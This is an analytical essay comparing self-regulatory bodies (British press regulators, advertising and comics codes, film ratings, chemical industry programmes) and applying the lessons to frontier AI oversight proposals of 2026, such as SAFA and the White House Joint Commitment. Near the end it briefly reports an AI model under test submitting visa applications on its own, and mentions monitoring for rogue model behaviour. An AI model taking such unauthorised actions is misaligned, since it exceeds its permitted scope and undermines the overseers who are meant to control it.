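Unlike the ASA and NAD, IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million, but only after completing a standards investigation. It began work in 2014, and by the end of 2025 it had not opened a standards investigation or fined anyone. Hacked Off's summary of 2025, on the media-law blog Inforrm, counts 53 upheld complaints out of more than 6,500, but none of the 53 led to a fine. The low proportion of upheld complaints means little by itself, because many complaints repeat one another or fall outside the code.

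When IPSO upholds a complaint, it can require a correction or make the newspaper publish the ruling. It can fine a newspaper for breaching the code only if the breaches are "serious and systemic", so a newspaper that commits one serious breach faces the same sanction as one that got a date wrong and refused to correct it.

The Press Recognition Panel's *IPSO fails to protect children, victims of crime, and the public* (2024) gives examples of IPSO's rulings. A reporter and a photographer from the Scottish Sun, in separate cars, followed a woman for 40 miles while she had a young child with her. IPSO's committee called this a "serious and egregious breach" and required the paper to publish the ruling, though not on its front page. The Greenock Telegraph identified an alleged victim of sexual assault and gave her home address, and it also only had to publish a ruling. The panel is a critic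 of IPSO, but IPSO itself made the findings of fact in these cases.

The Jewish Chronicle, a small London weekly, came much closer to the threshold. Brian Cathcart, a journalism professor who helped found Hacked Off, wrote in an article republished by Inforrm that the paper had broken the code 33 times in three years and admitted four libels. He estimated that a daily newspaper would have to break the code six times a month to match that rate. The comparison is rough because one article can contain several breaches, but no other IPSO member seems to have had a similar record.

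IPSO gave the paper's staff training in July and October 2021. In between, a group of people whom the paper had libelled, or whose complaints IPSO had upheld, asked for a standards investigation. That December, IPSO's board decided that an investigation would be disproportionate until it could see whether the training had worked. By June 2022 complaints about accuracy had fallen markedly and nobody had reported a new libel case, although the board still had "significant concerns" about how the paper handled complaints. It waited another six months or so and ended its active monitoring in February 2023. *Nearly ten years on IPSO looks unlikely to launch standards investigation* (Tobitt, 2023) takes this chronology from Sir Bill Jeffrey's review.

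Jeffrey thought the case for an investigation could be argued either way. He praised IPSO's "supportive, but challenging" work with the paper as what an effective regulator should do, and he did not want it to investigate for the sake of it. But he concluded that the chance of any future investigation was now "remote". If 33 breaches by one small paper did not justify an investigation, other publishers seem to have little reason to fear one.

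The paper did improve, and a fine might not have achieved that. But the first training came about three years into the run of breaches, so IPSO was slow to use even this gentle method. The improvement also did not prevent a later failure. In September 2024 the paper withdrew a series of articles about the war in Gaza by a freelance journalist whose account of his background had come into question, and several of its best-known columnists resigned. IPSO did not open a standards investigation then either.

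Jeffrey saw that IPSO had nothing between an ordinary ruling and what he called the "nuclear" option. He recommended that it consider a new category of "serious breach", which could lead to heavier penalties, including fines, for a single case. This category would have covered the car chase. In May 2024, a year after his report, the Press Recognition Panel still described corrections and adjudications as the only remedies for an individual breach, however serious, and no fine had followed by the end of 2025.

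In response to the review, IPSO's chief executive, Charlotte Dewar, agreed that a standards investigation should be a last resort. She said that working with publishers to improve standards had proved the most effective approach, and that IPSO would investigate if necessary. There is also a good argument for putting corrections ahead of fines, because a correction tells readers what was wrong and a fine does nothing for the person in the story. Jeffrey found that complainants often wanted a published apology "more than anything else". IPSO cannot order one, though its rival Impress can.

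Corrections have become less effective, however. Jeffrey pointed out that aggregators and social media spread an inaccurate headline to many more readers than will ever see the correction. Leveson had already concluded that adjudications embarrass editors without deterring repeat offenders. IPSO also does not have to choose between a correction and a fine, since it could impose both in the same case.

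### How large a penalty has to be

The standard economic account of deterrence goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. A firm that cares only about money will obey a rule if the penalty it expects is larger than what it would gain by breaking the rule:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the regulator catches and penalises the firm, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from the breach. Suppose a newspaper expects to make £200,000 from a story that breaks the code, and the fine would be £1 million. The fine deters the newspaper only if *p* is above 20%, because 20% of £1 million is £200,000. With a £500,000 fine, *p* would have to exceed 40%. A £150,000 fine would not deter the newspaper even if *p* were 100%.

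A *p* of 20% is hard to reach because somebody must notice the breach and complain, and the regulator must then uphold the complaint and choose to fine. If each of these four steps has an even chance, *p* is only about 6%, the expected penalty is £62,500, and the fine would have to be above £3.2 million. IPSO has never fined a publisher. Raising its maximum fine to £10 million would make no difference while publishers put the chance of a fine near zero.

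By the same formula the ASA should deter nobody, because its *F* is nil. Yet almost all the advertisers it rules against comply. The formula leaves out reputation and loss of distribution, which can be added to the penalty:

*p* × (*F* + *R* + *D*) > *G*

*R* is the firm's loss from bad publicity, and *D* is its loss when gatekeepers refuse its business. For example, an advertiser might gain £200,000 from a false claim and face no fine, but stand to lose £50,000 in sales through bad publicity and £600,000 if platforms stopped carrying its advertisements. It has a financial reason to obey if *p*, the probability of incurring these losses, exceeds about 31%.

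Platforms and media owners generally refuse advertisers that defy a ruling, so an advertiser that gives in when caught avoids nearly all of *D*. Before the ruling it risks only some bad publicity, and if the campaign has already finished, it loses nothing by withdrawing the advertisement. The ASA therefore gives firms a strong reason to obey a ruling but a much weaker reason to obey the code in the first place, which would explain how a compliance rate near 100% can coexist with widespread breaches. T-Mobile appears to have used this gap when it ran successive versions of its 20% claim.

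The ESRB can fine publishers up to $1 million for failing to disclose content, somewhat less than IPSO's maximum of £1 million. Outsiders know little about how often it fines them, and the fine is probably the lesser threat. When the ESRB re-rated Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas, the lost sales and returned stock cost its publisher far more than $1 million. A publisher can't avoid that loss by apologising, because the discs are already in the shops. For video games, *D* takes effect with the ruling itself, so it deters the original breach.

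The formula also assumes that firms calculate whether a breach is worthwhile, but many breaches are mistakes, which training may prevent better than any fine. People inside a firm can also have more at stake than the firm does. An editor, for example, may dread publishing an adjudication that rivals will read. A fine with a fixed maximum deters less as the gain from a breach grows. If a frontier developer stood to make £100 million by releasing a model a month early, a £1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

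### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known account of how mild and severe sanctions work together is Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which presents enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator uses persuasion, and most cases end there. If a firm does not co-operate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. If the firm starts to co-operate, the regulator moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite's central claim is that persuasion works because firms know they could ultimately lose their licence.

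They also warned against having one drastic sanction and few milder ones, because the regulator can rarely justify using the drastic one, and firms come to understand this.

IPSO fits the warning almost exactly. In 2016 its first reviewer, Sir Joseph Pilling, found publishers "very concerned about the threat of a standards investigation". They thought one was inevitable, and each was anxious not to be its subject. Seven years later Jeffrey called the prospect of an investigation remote. The maximum fine had not changed, but publishers had seen IPSO decline to use it. Jeffrey's "serious breach" category would have added the intermediate step that IPSO lacked.

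The ASA settles far more cases informally than it formally investigates, as it should. According to the ASA, it settled 2,794 cases informally in 2025, and in 2,728 of those it upheld the complaint or the advertiser took action. It opened only 383 formal investigations. But this pattern doesn't show that the strongest sanctions are credible, since IPSO also resolves most of its cases at the lowest level. The ASA differs in its intermediate sanctions, which it can impose without an advertiser's agreement and which cost the advertiser money. Other bodies control the strongest sanctions and may decline to act, and the CMA's new fines help only if the CMA takes an interest in ordinary advertising cases.

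NAD provides the most direct evidence for Ayres and Braithwaite's claim because its own sanctions are so weak. Companies that had ignored it came back within weeks of hearing from the FTC, so the prospect of tougher sanctions at the top of the pyramid was clearly part of the reason they returned. The FTC's practice of sending companies back to NAD also matches their advice to move back down the pyramid when a firm co-operates.

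If companies cooperate because they fear FTC action, they should refuse more often when they expect the FTC to be lenient. The referral counts are at least compatible with that. ANA counted fewer than ten referrals a year from 2010 to 2016, then 15 in 2017 and 16 in 2018, and it dated the increase to President Trump's arrival in office. Referrals were low from 2021 to 2024, when the FTC's leadership was more willing to sue, and apparently rose again in 2025, after Trump's return.

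The numbers are small, and other things changed too. NAD started more cases of its own, which often involve firms that have never heard of it. Referrals had also already begun to rise in 2024. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau told NAD's conference in September 2025 that the handling of referrals would be "business as usual", according to BBB National Programs' *NAD 2025* (2025). T-Mobile declined to take part in the 5G case less than three months later.

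## How self-regulators come to serve their members

A self-regulatory body can keep the same code and powers for decades while becoming more useful to its members and less useful to everyone else. This can happen through weak enforcement, and IPSO's unused power to fine may be an example. A body can also write rules that barely burden its biggest members but drive out smaller rivals, or it can apply unchanged rules a little more loosely each year. The best-documented cases of these three forms of capture come from the British press, American comic books and Hollywood's age ratings.

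### Press councils under threat

In October 1946 MPs voted by 270 to 157 for a Royal Commission on the press, according to Hansard's *Press Council Bill*. The commission's 1949 report recommended a General Council of the Press with an outside chairman, about one lay member in five, and the power to hear complaints from anybody. Publishers argued over the plan for three years. In November 1952 a Labour backbencher, C. J. Simmons, introduced a bill to create a council by statute, and by late February 1953 the newspapers had published draft proposals for a voluntary council (Hansard, 1953).

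The council that opened in 1953 had no lay members or outside chairman, and it normally heard complaints only from people affected by a story. The historian Adrian Bingham calls the publishers' scheme "so tame it is amazing they got away with it".

A second Royal Commission, in 1962, gave the press two years to reform the council or face legislation. Newspapers moved faster this time and admitted lay members. In 1972 a government committee on privacy asked for half the members to come from outside the industry, but industry members kept a two-to-one majority. In 1977 a third Royal Commission asked for a written code of practice, and the council refused. Street, Harker and Cross, in *Public Inquiries and UK Press Regulation*, trace the next change to a 1989 backbench bill on the right of reply, which reached its third reading. The government then set up the committee whose report led to the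 PCC. The committee's chairman, Sir David Calcutt, reviewed the PCC in 1993 and judged that it had not done enough. He called for a statutory regime, but in 1995 ministers decided not to act.

The Leveson Inquiry saw a repeating pattern in press regulation, in which a scandal leads to an inquiry, the industry makes modest reforms, and standards slip again once politicians lose interest. Harker, Street and Cross (2016), in *'Moving in concentric circles'?*, think that account is too neat. The Cabinet papers they read show that the early inquiries mainly concerned newspaper ownership. Herbert Morrison, the deputy prime minister, told colleagues in 1946 that he did not expect the first inquiry to produce legislation, because publicity alone would stop bad practices. The threat of a statute was therefore weaker than it looked from outside. Newspapers still made changes when they faced a bill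 or a deadline, but they mostly ignored the recommendations of 1972 and 1977, which no legislation followed.

### The PCC and phone hacking

Lord Wakeham, who became the PCC's chair in 1995, told the Leveson Inquiry that the industry wanted someone "who could stop statutory control by getting the standards up to an acceptable level". His job was both to constrain newspapers and to protect them from Parliament. The Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and Its Effectiveness* found that interviewers asked his successors whether they believed in self-regulation.

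The PCC's 16 staff did some things well. They ran a 24-hour helpline, and when Gerry McCann asked for help after his daughter's disappearance, photographers quickly stopped taking pictures of his younger children. Most complainants who accepted a mediated settlement were satisfied with it. But the published figures did not count mediated cases as breaches. An internal memo recorded 142 breaches that needed remedial action in 2009 at two publishers, Express Newspapers and News International, while the PCC issued 18 adverse adjudications that year for the whole industry.

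The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) received its first serious warning about illegal newsgathering in November 2003 from Richard Thomas, the Information Commissioner, who enforced data protection law. Thomas had evidence that newspapers were buying private data from an investigator who obtained it illegally, and he asked the PCC to condemn the practice. Its chair, Sir Christopher Meyer, first wanted firmer evidence against named journalists. More than 16 months later, the PCC issued a guidance note of no more than three pages, most of it about the exemptions that journalists could claim. It did not mention the prosecutions that had resulted from Thomas's investigation.

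In January 2007 a court jailed Clive Goodman, the royal editor of the News of the World, and Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator, for listening to the voicemails of royal staff. The judge said that Mulcaire had also dealt with others at the newspaper. Its editor, Andy Coulson, resigned and was replaced by Colin Myler, who had been working in New York. Within weeks of Myler's arrival, the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) wrote to ask him how he would prevent a repetition, but it did not try to find out whether other reporters had hacked phones.

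The PCC never questioned Coulson, explaining that he had left the industry and no longer answered to it. Yet it had earlier questioned two Daily Mirror journalists after the paper dismissed them. Sir Brian Cubbon, the PCC's Charter Commissioner, had recommended interviewing Coulson. A lay member of the commission had a different reason to be wary of going further, writing in an email that "we don't want to alienate everybody!"

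The report, published in May 2007, concluded that there was no evidence of a conspiracy beyond Goodman and Mulcaire, although the PCC had not looked for any. That November, Meyer wrote to the chairman of PressBoF, the industry's funding body, that he had been extremely worried about the damage the case could do to self-regulation. He said the report had gone down well, "effectively killing the case as an issue in Westminster and Whitehall". His letter is the clearest surviving evidence that the PCC valued the inquiry for relieving political pressure.

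The case returned to the news on 9 July 2009, when the Guardian reported that the News of the World's owner had paid more than £1 million to settle claims that threatened to expose more hacking. One claimant was Gordon Taylor, head of the footballers' union. The Guardian's reporter, Nick Davies, then showed a parliamentary committee an email to Mulcaire from a junior News of the World reporter. It contained a transcript of hacked voicemails and a note that it was "for Neville", the first name of the paper's chief reporter, Neville Thurlbeck.

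The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) opened a second inquiry to establish whether the newspaper had misled it in 2007. It had no power to demand documents and did not ask for any. It relied mostly on letters from Myler, the editor whose earlier assurances were in question. The *PCC report on phone message tapping allegations* (2009) records his answers. He said that email searches had found no sign that anyone but Goodman was involved, that the junior reporter remembered nothing about the email except creating it, and that Thurlbeck denied having seen it. The police also insisted that there had been only a handful of victims. The PCC weighed these on-the-record statements against the Guardian's anonymous sources and found nothing to suggest that Myler's newspaper had materially misled it. It added that the Guardian's stories "did not quite live up to the dramatic billing".

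Leveson identified four facts that were reason enough to suspect the PCC had been misled, though he accepted that none of them proved it. They were the email, the very large payment to Taylor, the judge's remarks in 2007, and a lawyer's account that a police officer had told him the case involved some 6,000 people. Alan Rusbridger, the Guardian's editor, resigned from the committee that writes the Editors' Code. The Prime Minister, David Cameron, later told the inquiry that he had relied partly on the PCC's reports when he decided to employ Coulson.

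Serving editors sat on the PCC throughout. One of them, Tina Weaver of the Sunday Mirror, was a member when the 2009 report came out. In 2015 a High Court judge in a civil case found that she had been involved in hacking, according to Prospect. The finding shows why a complainant might not want editors judging one another, though it does not show that she influenced the report.

In July 2011 the public learned that the News of the World had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. On 6 July the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) withdrew its report on phone hacking, accepting that it could "no longer stand by" the report's assertions (*Statement from the PCC on phone hacking following meeting today*, 2011). Baroness Buscombe, the chair in 2009, told the Leveson Inquiry that she regretted the report and was "never comfortable" putting her name to it (Cooper, 2012, *Buscombe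 "regrets" PCC phone hacking report*).

Buscombe defended the PCC by saying that critics would have called it useless if it had done nothing. She had a point, and the police, who had far greater powers, had also played down the number of victims. But Leveson thought the PCC could have been honest and said publicly that it could not investigate. He concluded that it was a complaints body that had let people believe it was a regulator, and that the system ran "for the benefit of the press not of the public". He wrote that it announced serious reform only under "unprecedented scrutiny and extreme threat" (reproduced in Inforrm, 2012).

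IPSO was more forceful at first. In roughly its first year it ordered seven front-page corrections from national newspapers, and the Daily Mail warned its staff about a regulator with "draconian powers", according to The Independent's *The long wait for Leveson Part 2*. But in more than a decade it has not fined anyone. In 2024, Parliament repealed section 40, and neither Labour nor the Conservatives mentioned press regulation in their manifestos. Street and colleagues attribute much of this to politicians' fear of newspapers. The media historian Tom O'Malley more directly blames the proprietors' control of the regulator's money. The two explanations fit together, since politicians who fear the press are unlikely to take that control away.

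### The Comics Code

In the spring of 1954 a US Senate subcommittee held televised hearings on whether crime and horror comics were turning children into delinquents. William Gaines, whose company EC published Tales from the Crypt, volunteered to testify and did badly, telling the senators that a cover showing a woman's severed head was in good taste for a horror comic. That autumn most of the other publishers formed the Comics Magazine Association of America, adopted a code and hired a New York magistrate, Charles Murphy, to apply it. His staff read each comic before it went to press, and those that passed carried a seal on the cover. Many wholesalers feared local boycotts and would not handle a comic without the seal.

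The Comics Code banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles, restricted the use of "crime", and prohibited vampires, werewolves, ghouls and the walking dead. EC Comics published The Vault of Horror and Crime SuspenStories. The publishers of Superman and Archie had much less to give up, and the head of Archie Comics, John Goldwater, was a leader of the association that adopted the code. EC's publisher, William Gaines, cancelled his horror and crime titles and launched milder ones without the code's seal. Wholesalers returned bundles of them unopened, so he joined the association.

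Gaines's last quarrel with Murphy was over "Judgment Day", a science-fiction story about prejudice whose final panel reveals that the astronaut hero is black. Murphy's office wanted the character changed, though no rule required it. Gaines threatened to take the dispute to the newspapers and printed the story unchanged in an issue dated February 1956, the last comic book EC published. The company survived on Mad, which the code didn't cover because Gaines had already turned it into a magazine.

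It is harder to establish whether rivals wrote the code to destroy EC. Gaines believed they did, and the banned words closely matched his titles. But the public was angry about horror comics in particular, so any code that responded to that anger would have hurt EC more than most publishers. Other members of the association also published horror and had to stop. The number of titles on sale fell from about 650 to 250 between 1954 and 1956, by David Hajdu's count in *The Ten-Cent Plague* (2008), although television was also drawing children away.

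The treatment of large publishers is better evidence of favouritism than the code's wording. Dell, the biggest, never joined the association and sold Disney comics without the seal because wholesalers trusted the name. In 1971 Marvel published three issues of Spider-Man without the seal because they contained a story against drug abuse, which the code did not allow. They sold normally, and the association soon relaxed its rule on drugs. When EC published comics without the seal in 1955, wholesalers returned them unopened. Gatekeepers enforce a code most readily against firms whose products they can do without.

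### Studio films and independent films

A film's rating affects its ticket sales because it determines who can see it. Anyone can see a film rated PG (parental guidance) or PG-13, which warns parents of children under 13. Under-17s need an adult with them to see an R-rated film. Many cinemas avoid films with the strictest rating, NC-17, so a director whose film gets it usually cuts the film or releases it unrated.

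In Kirby Dick's documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006), South Park co-creator Matt Stone recalled that the ratings board gave his independent comedy *Orgazmo* an NC-17 and would not say which scenes were the problem. When he later made the South Park film for Paramount, a member of the association that runs the board, the board sent detailed notes on what to change, and the film came out with an R. The documentary is openly hostile to the board, and Stone is comparing two different films, so his account only suggests that the board might favor the association's members.

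David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson studied this more systematically in *The Ratings Game* (2011), comparing films' ratings with independent scores of their sexual content, violence and language. Films from the major studios, and films whose producers and directors were better connected in the industry, got more lenient ratings than others with similar scores. This is good evidence of an advantage, though not necessarily of deliberate bias. The scores cannot capture everything that raters react to, and experienced studios may know what to trim. They can also afford to cut and resubmit a film many times. Even without bias, a stricter rating can still shrink an independent film's audience.

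In 2007 the association responded to some of this criticism by agreeing to publish more of its rules and to lift its ban on film-makers comparing their work with scenes in other films during appeals. Without such comparisons, a director could hardly argue that the board had treated a studio's film more leniently.

### Ratings that loosened

Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota, of the Harvard School of Public Health, tested whether films with the same rating had become more extreme over time. Their 2004 paper, *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films*, covered 1,906 films released in the United States from 1992 to 2003. They used content scores from review services that count things like violent acts and swear words for parents. Violence and sex had increased in PG films, sex and profanity in R films, and all three in PG-13 films. A PG-13 film in 2003 could contain material that would probably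 have earned an R ten years earlier.

Gun violence shows the same trend over a longer period. Brad Bushman and colleagues, in *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (2013), sampled 945 films from the most popular of each year since 1950. Gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985, the first full year of that rating, and by 2012 it exceeded that in R films. Studios have a clear reason to want violent films rated PG-13, because they can then sell tickets to unaccompanied 14-year-olds.

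The board replies that its job is to predict what most American parents would think, and that parents' views have changed, so a rating that reflected the views of parents in 1968 would be useless to parents today. Surveys for the association regularly find that most parents consider the ratings helpful. The reply has some merit, and Thompson and Yokota's method can't refute it because they measured the content of films, not parents' views.

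An experiment on parents complicates both accounts. Daniel Romer and colleagues, in *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies* (2014), showed 1,000 parents violent or sexual scenes from popular films and asked after each one how old a child should be to see the film. The average answer fell from about 17 after the first scene to about 14 after the last. Raters, who watch films for a living, could become more lenient in the same way without any pressure from studios, and parents who see the resulting films would gradually come to agree with them. The board could distinguish its own drift from the public's by asking a new group of parents to rate old films without knowing the original ratings.

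Even if the drift is unintentional, it favors the members. Studios complain about ratings they find too strict and can appeal them, but nobody has a similar right to appeal a rating that is too mild.

### Responsible Care

Each of these cases covers a single industry, with no comparison group. The chemical industry offers a better test, because some American companies joined its self-regulation programme and others did not. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of chemical companies fell sharply. A few years later the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, which committed its members to codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had no explicit penalty for those that fell behind.

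Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions reports that large American plants must file with the government each year, covering about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They scored each plant by the gap between its actual emissions and those expected for its size and type, then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

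Members improved more slowly than non-members. They had also tended to be heavier polluters to begin with, perhaps because companies with bad records joined partly to reassure customers and neighbours. They may have improved more slowly because their pollution was harder to reduce. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger allowed for such differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and still found that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

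The same two economists estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and can kill its workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on people downwind. The voluntary programme seems to have helped companies make changes that were already in their interest, and to have had no effect, or a harmful one, where change was not in their interest.

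In the 2000s the association changed the programme to require outside auditors to certify each member. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), by Martina Vidovic, Magali Delmas and Neha Khanna, found that after the change members reduced pollution relative to non-members. The association also introduced public reporting of members' performance at about the same time, so the audits may not account for all of the improvement. The contrast with the earlier studies is still striking, since the association and much of its membership were the same.

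### What a threat of legislation achieves

Cusumano and colleagues conclude that self-regulation works best alongside a credible threat of government regulation, though they call their sample small and exploratory. If they are right, self-regulatory bodies should get stronger when legislation looks likely and weaker when that threat fades. The British press fits this pattern. Publishers offered a council three months after Simmons's bill and the PCC after the Calcutt inquiry, and they gave IPSO the power to fine after the Leveson inquiry. Each time they gave less than the inquiry had asked for, and enforcement was disappointing once Parliament had moved on.

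Scandals and threats of legislation usually arrive together, so it is hard to tell whether publishers feared a statute or were embarrassed. American video games are a partial counterexample. The Supreme Court's 2011 ruling against California's law removed the main legislative threat to the industry, but shops were no more willing to sell Mature-rated games to the FTC's undercover shoppers in the next survey, published in 2013. Standards may have held because only two years had passed and the FTC was still sending in shoppers.

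Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) suggests that a threat can get an organisation to sign up to self-regulation, but continuing surveillance gets it to follow through. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act that had promised to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if government inspectors watched them closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties. This would also explain the record of the press, where threats were prominent but occasional and no public authority checked newspapers in between.

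The ASA did strengthen under threat at least once. In 1974 Shirley Williams, the minister for consumer protection, criticised the system as inadequate, and the industry responded with a levy that outlasted the threat and still funds the ASA. In 1988 new regulations let the Office of Fair Trading go to court over misleading advertisements, and the Office soon obtained an injunction against a slimming-products company that had defied the ASA. In 2011 the ASA began covering companies' own websites, although Parliament was not considering a bill to replace it. The ASA's record has gaps, but it has not collapsed repeatedly as the press regulators have.

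Rivals and media owners are one plausible reason why self-regulation has worked better in advertising than in the press. A broadband company that loses customers to a rival's false claim about speed has a reason to complain and wants the ASA to be strong enough to act, whereas a newspaper that loses readers to a rival's intrusive scoop has more reason to get a scoop of its own. Media owners who sell advertising space depend on readers trusting the ads, so refusing an occasional dishonest advertiser protects the rest of their income. In the press, the publisher that breaks the code also owns the pages, so no separate media owner can refuse to print the story.

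This explanation predicts that the ASA's system should do worst where neither group has much to gain, and it largely does. Influencers publish their own advertisements and often fail to label them. Researchers have also found voluntary codes ineffective most often in alcohol and children's food, where competing companies share an interest in loose rules. Part of the ASA's steadiness must come from elsewhere, though, because broadcasters answer to Ofcom whether or not honest advertising is profitable. Since 1988 the ASA, unlike any British press regulator past or present, has also been backed by a public authority that could act without waiting for a new scandal.

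## The oversight bodies proposed for frontier AI in 2026

No federal authority backs self-regulation by American AI developers as public bodies have backed the ASA since 1988, and nearly all the attempts to fill that gap in 2026 were voluntary.

### From a federal plan to an industry one

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of new models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems during a 30-day window. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

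On 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would copy state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and then stop the states from regulating the same issues. OpenAI also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but it would take away the states' power to go further. CAISI was in poor shape to take on more work. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026).

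Hassabis published his essay on 14 July. Nine days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA. The White House drafted an order for a joint public-private body. The fullest public account of what happened next is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, an article for a Chinese financial news site that relays The Information's reporting. According to the article, the order stalled because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

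This account depends on unnamed sources. If it is right, SAFA's origins differ from those of the ASA, which British advertisers set up partly to avoid state regulation. Three leading AI developers asked for state supervision, and the heads of two other companies helped to prevent it.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three developers had been discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to co-ordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, and news of the SAFA plan followed on 24 September.

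On 29 September the White House produced an agreement of its own. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It asks each company to do four things:

- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- give its oversight staff enough power to stop models from breaking into computer systems
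- bring in independent auditors
- have an independent committee of its board review progress

Trump called the agreement between the White House and major AI developers "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

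Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). By 4 October he had named four officials to lead what he calls the Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the SEC, and so supervised FINRA, from 2017 to 2020.

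The Force's first action followed an incident at Anthropic in which a model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In mid-October the Force adopted a charter and told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear how the Force would act on this warning, since it has no legal powers of its own.

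The Joint Commitment at first had no deadlines, but on 3 December the Force and the six companies agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

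European governments started a separate effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign.

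SAFA was still a plan in early December. The three companies had not announced a launch, a chief executive, a budget or a list of members, although their target was late 2026 or early 2027.

### What the SEC adds to FINRA

FINRA's power comes from federal securities law. With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the American public must belong to it, and members' fees pay for most of its work. Suppose a broker sells a risky fund to a retired couple who asked for something safe. FINRA's examiners might find the sale during a routine inspection, even if the couple never complained. FINRA could fine the broker, order it to repay the couple or suspend it. The broker could appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. If FINRA expelled the broker, the broker could not continue that business as a non-member.

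The SEC also oversees FINRA. FINRA must submit rule changes to the SEC, which puts them out for public comment and can reject them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules without its agreement, inspect its work and remove its directors for misconduct. If FINRA is too lenient with a broker, the SEC can bring its own case. Senator Warren's complaints show that these powers have not ended suspicions of capture, but the SEC is outside the industry and has both the information to notice a lenient decision and the power to change it.

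SAFA as planned has no such supervisor. It also could not make membership compulsory without a law behind it, so developers could leave, unlike brokers under FINRA.

### SAFA and the Joint Commitment, part by part

The companies have published much less about SAFA than the White House has about the Joint Commitment, so most of the information in the middle column of this table comes from what people involved told journalists.

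| Part | SAFA, as reported | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Nothing published | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Appointments | The companies' working group is considering candidates | Each company forms its own safety team and board committee |
| Rules | SAFA would write common standards | Each company sets its own minimum standards |
| Coverage | Undecided beyond the three founders | Six signatories |
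| Detection | Outside tests before release, incident reports, certified auditors | Internal team, outside auditor, incident reports to the Force |
| Sanctions | Nothing published | None |
| Public backstop | None planned | None with legal powers |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that funding should "likely mostly come from industry", because a testing body needs expensive computing power and has to compete for technical staff. Nobody has said whether the founders would pay SAFA equal shares, how many years ahead they would commit, or whether one of them could cut its payment after a decision it disliked. IPSO's history suggests that the last two matter most.

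Under the Joint Commitment, the auditor works for the company it examines. Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow common standards and are inspected by a public regulator. An AI auditor hired this December has no such standards or regulator. SAFA could fill part of this gap, since it plans to set qualifications for auditors, among other tasks, but the six companies will probably have signed contracts with their first auditors before SAFA can certify anyone.

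The working group has discussed Sriram Krishnan, Arati Prabhakar, Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg for the senior posts, according to 李. Krishnan advised the Trump White House on AI policy until June 2026, Prabhakar ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Rice is a former secretary of state. The three companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026), but had not yet formally contacted some of the others.

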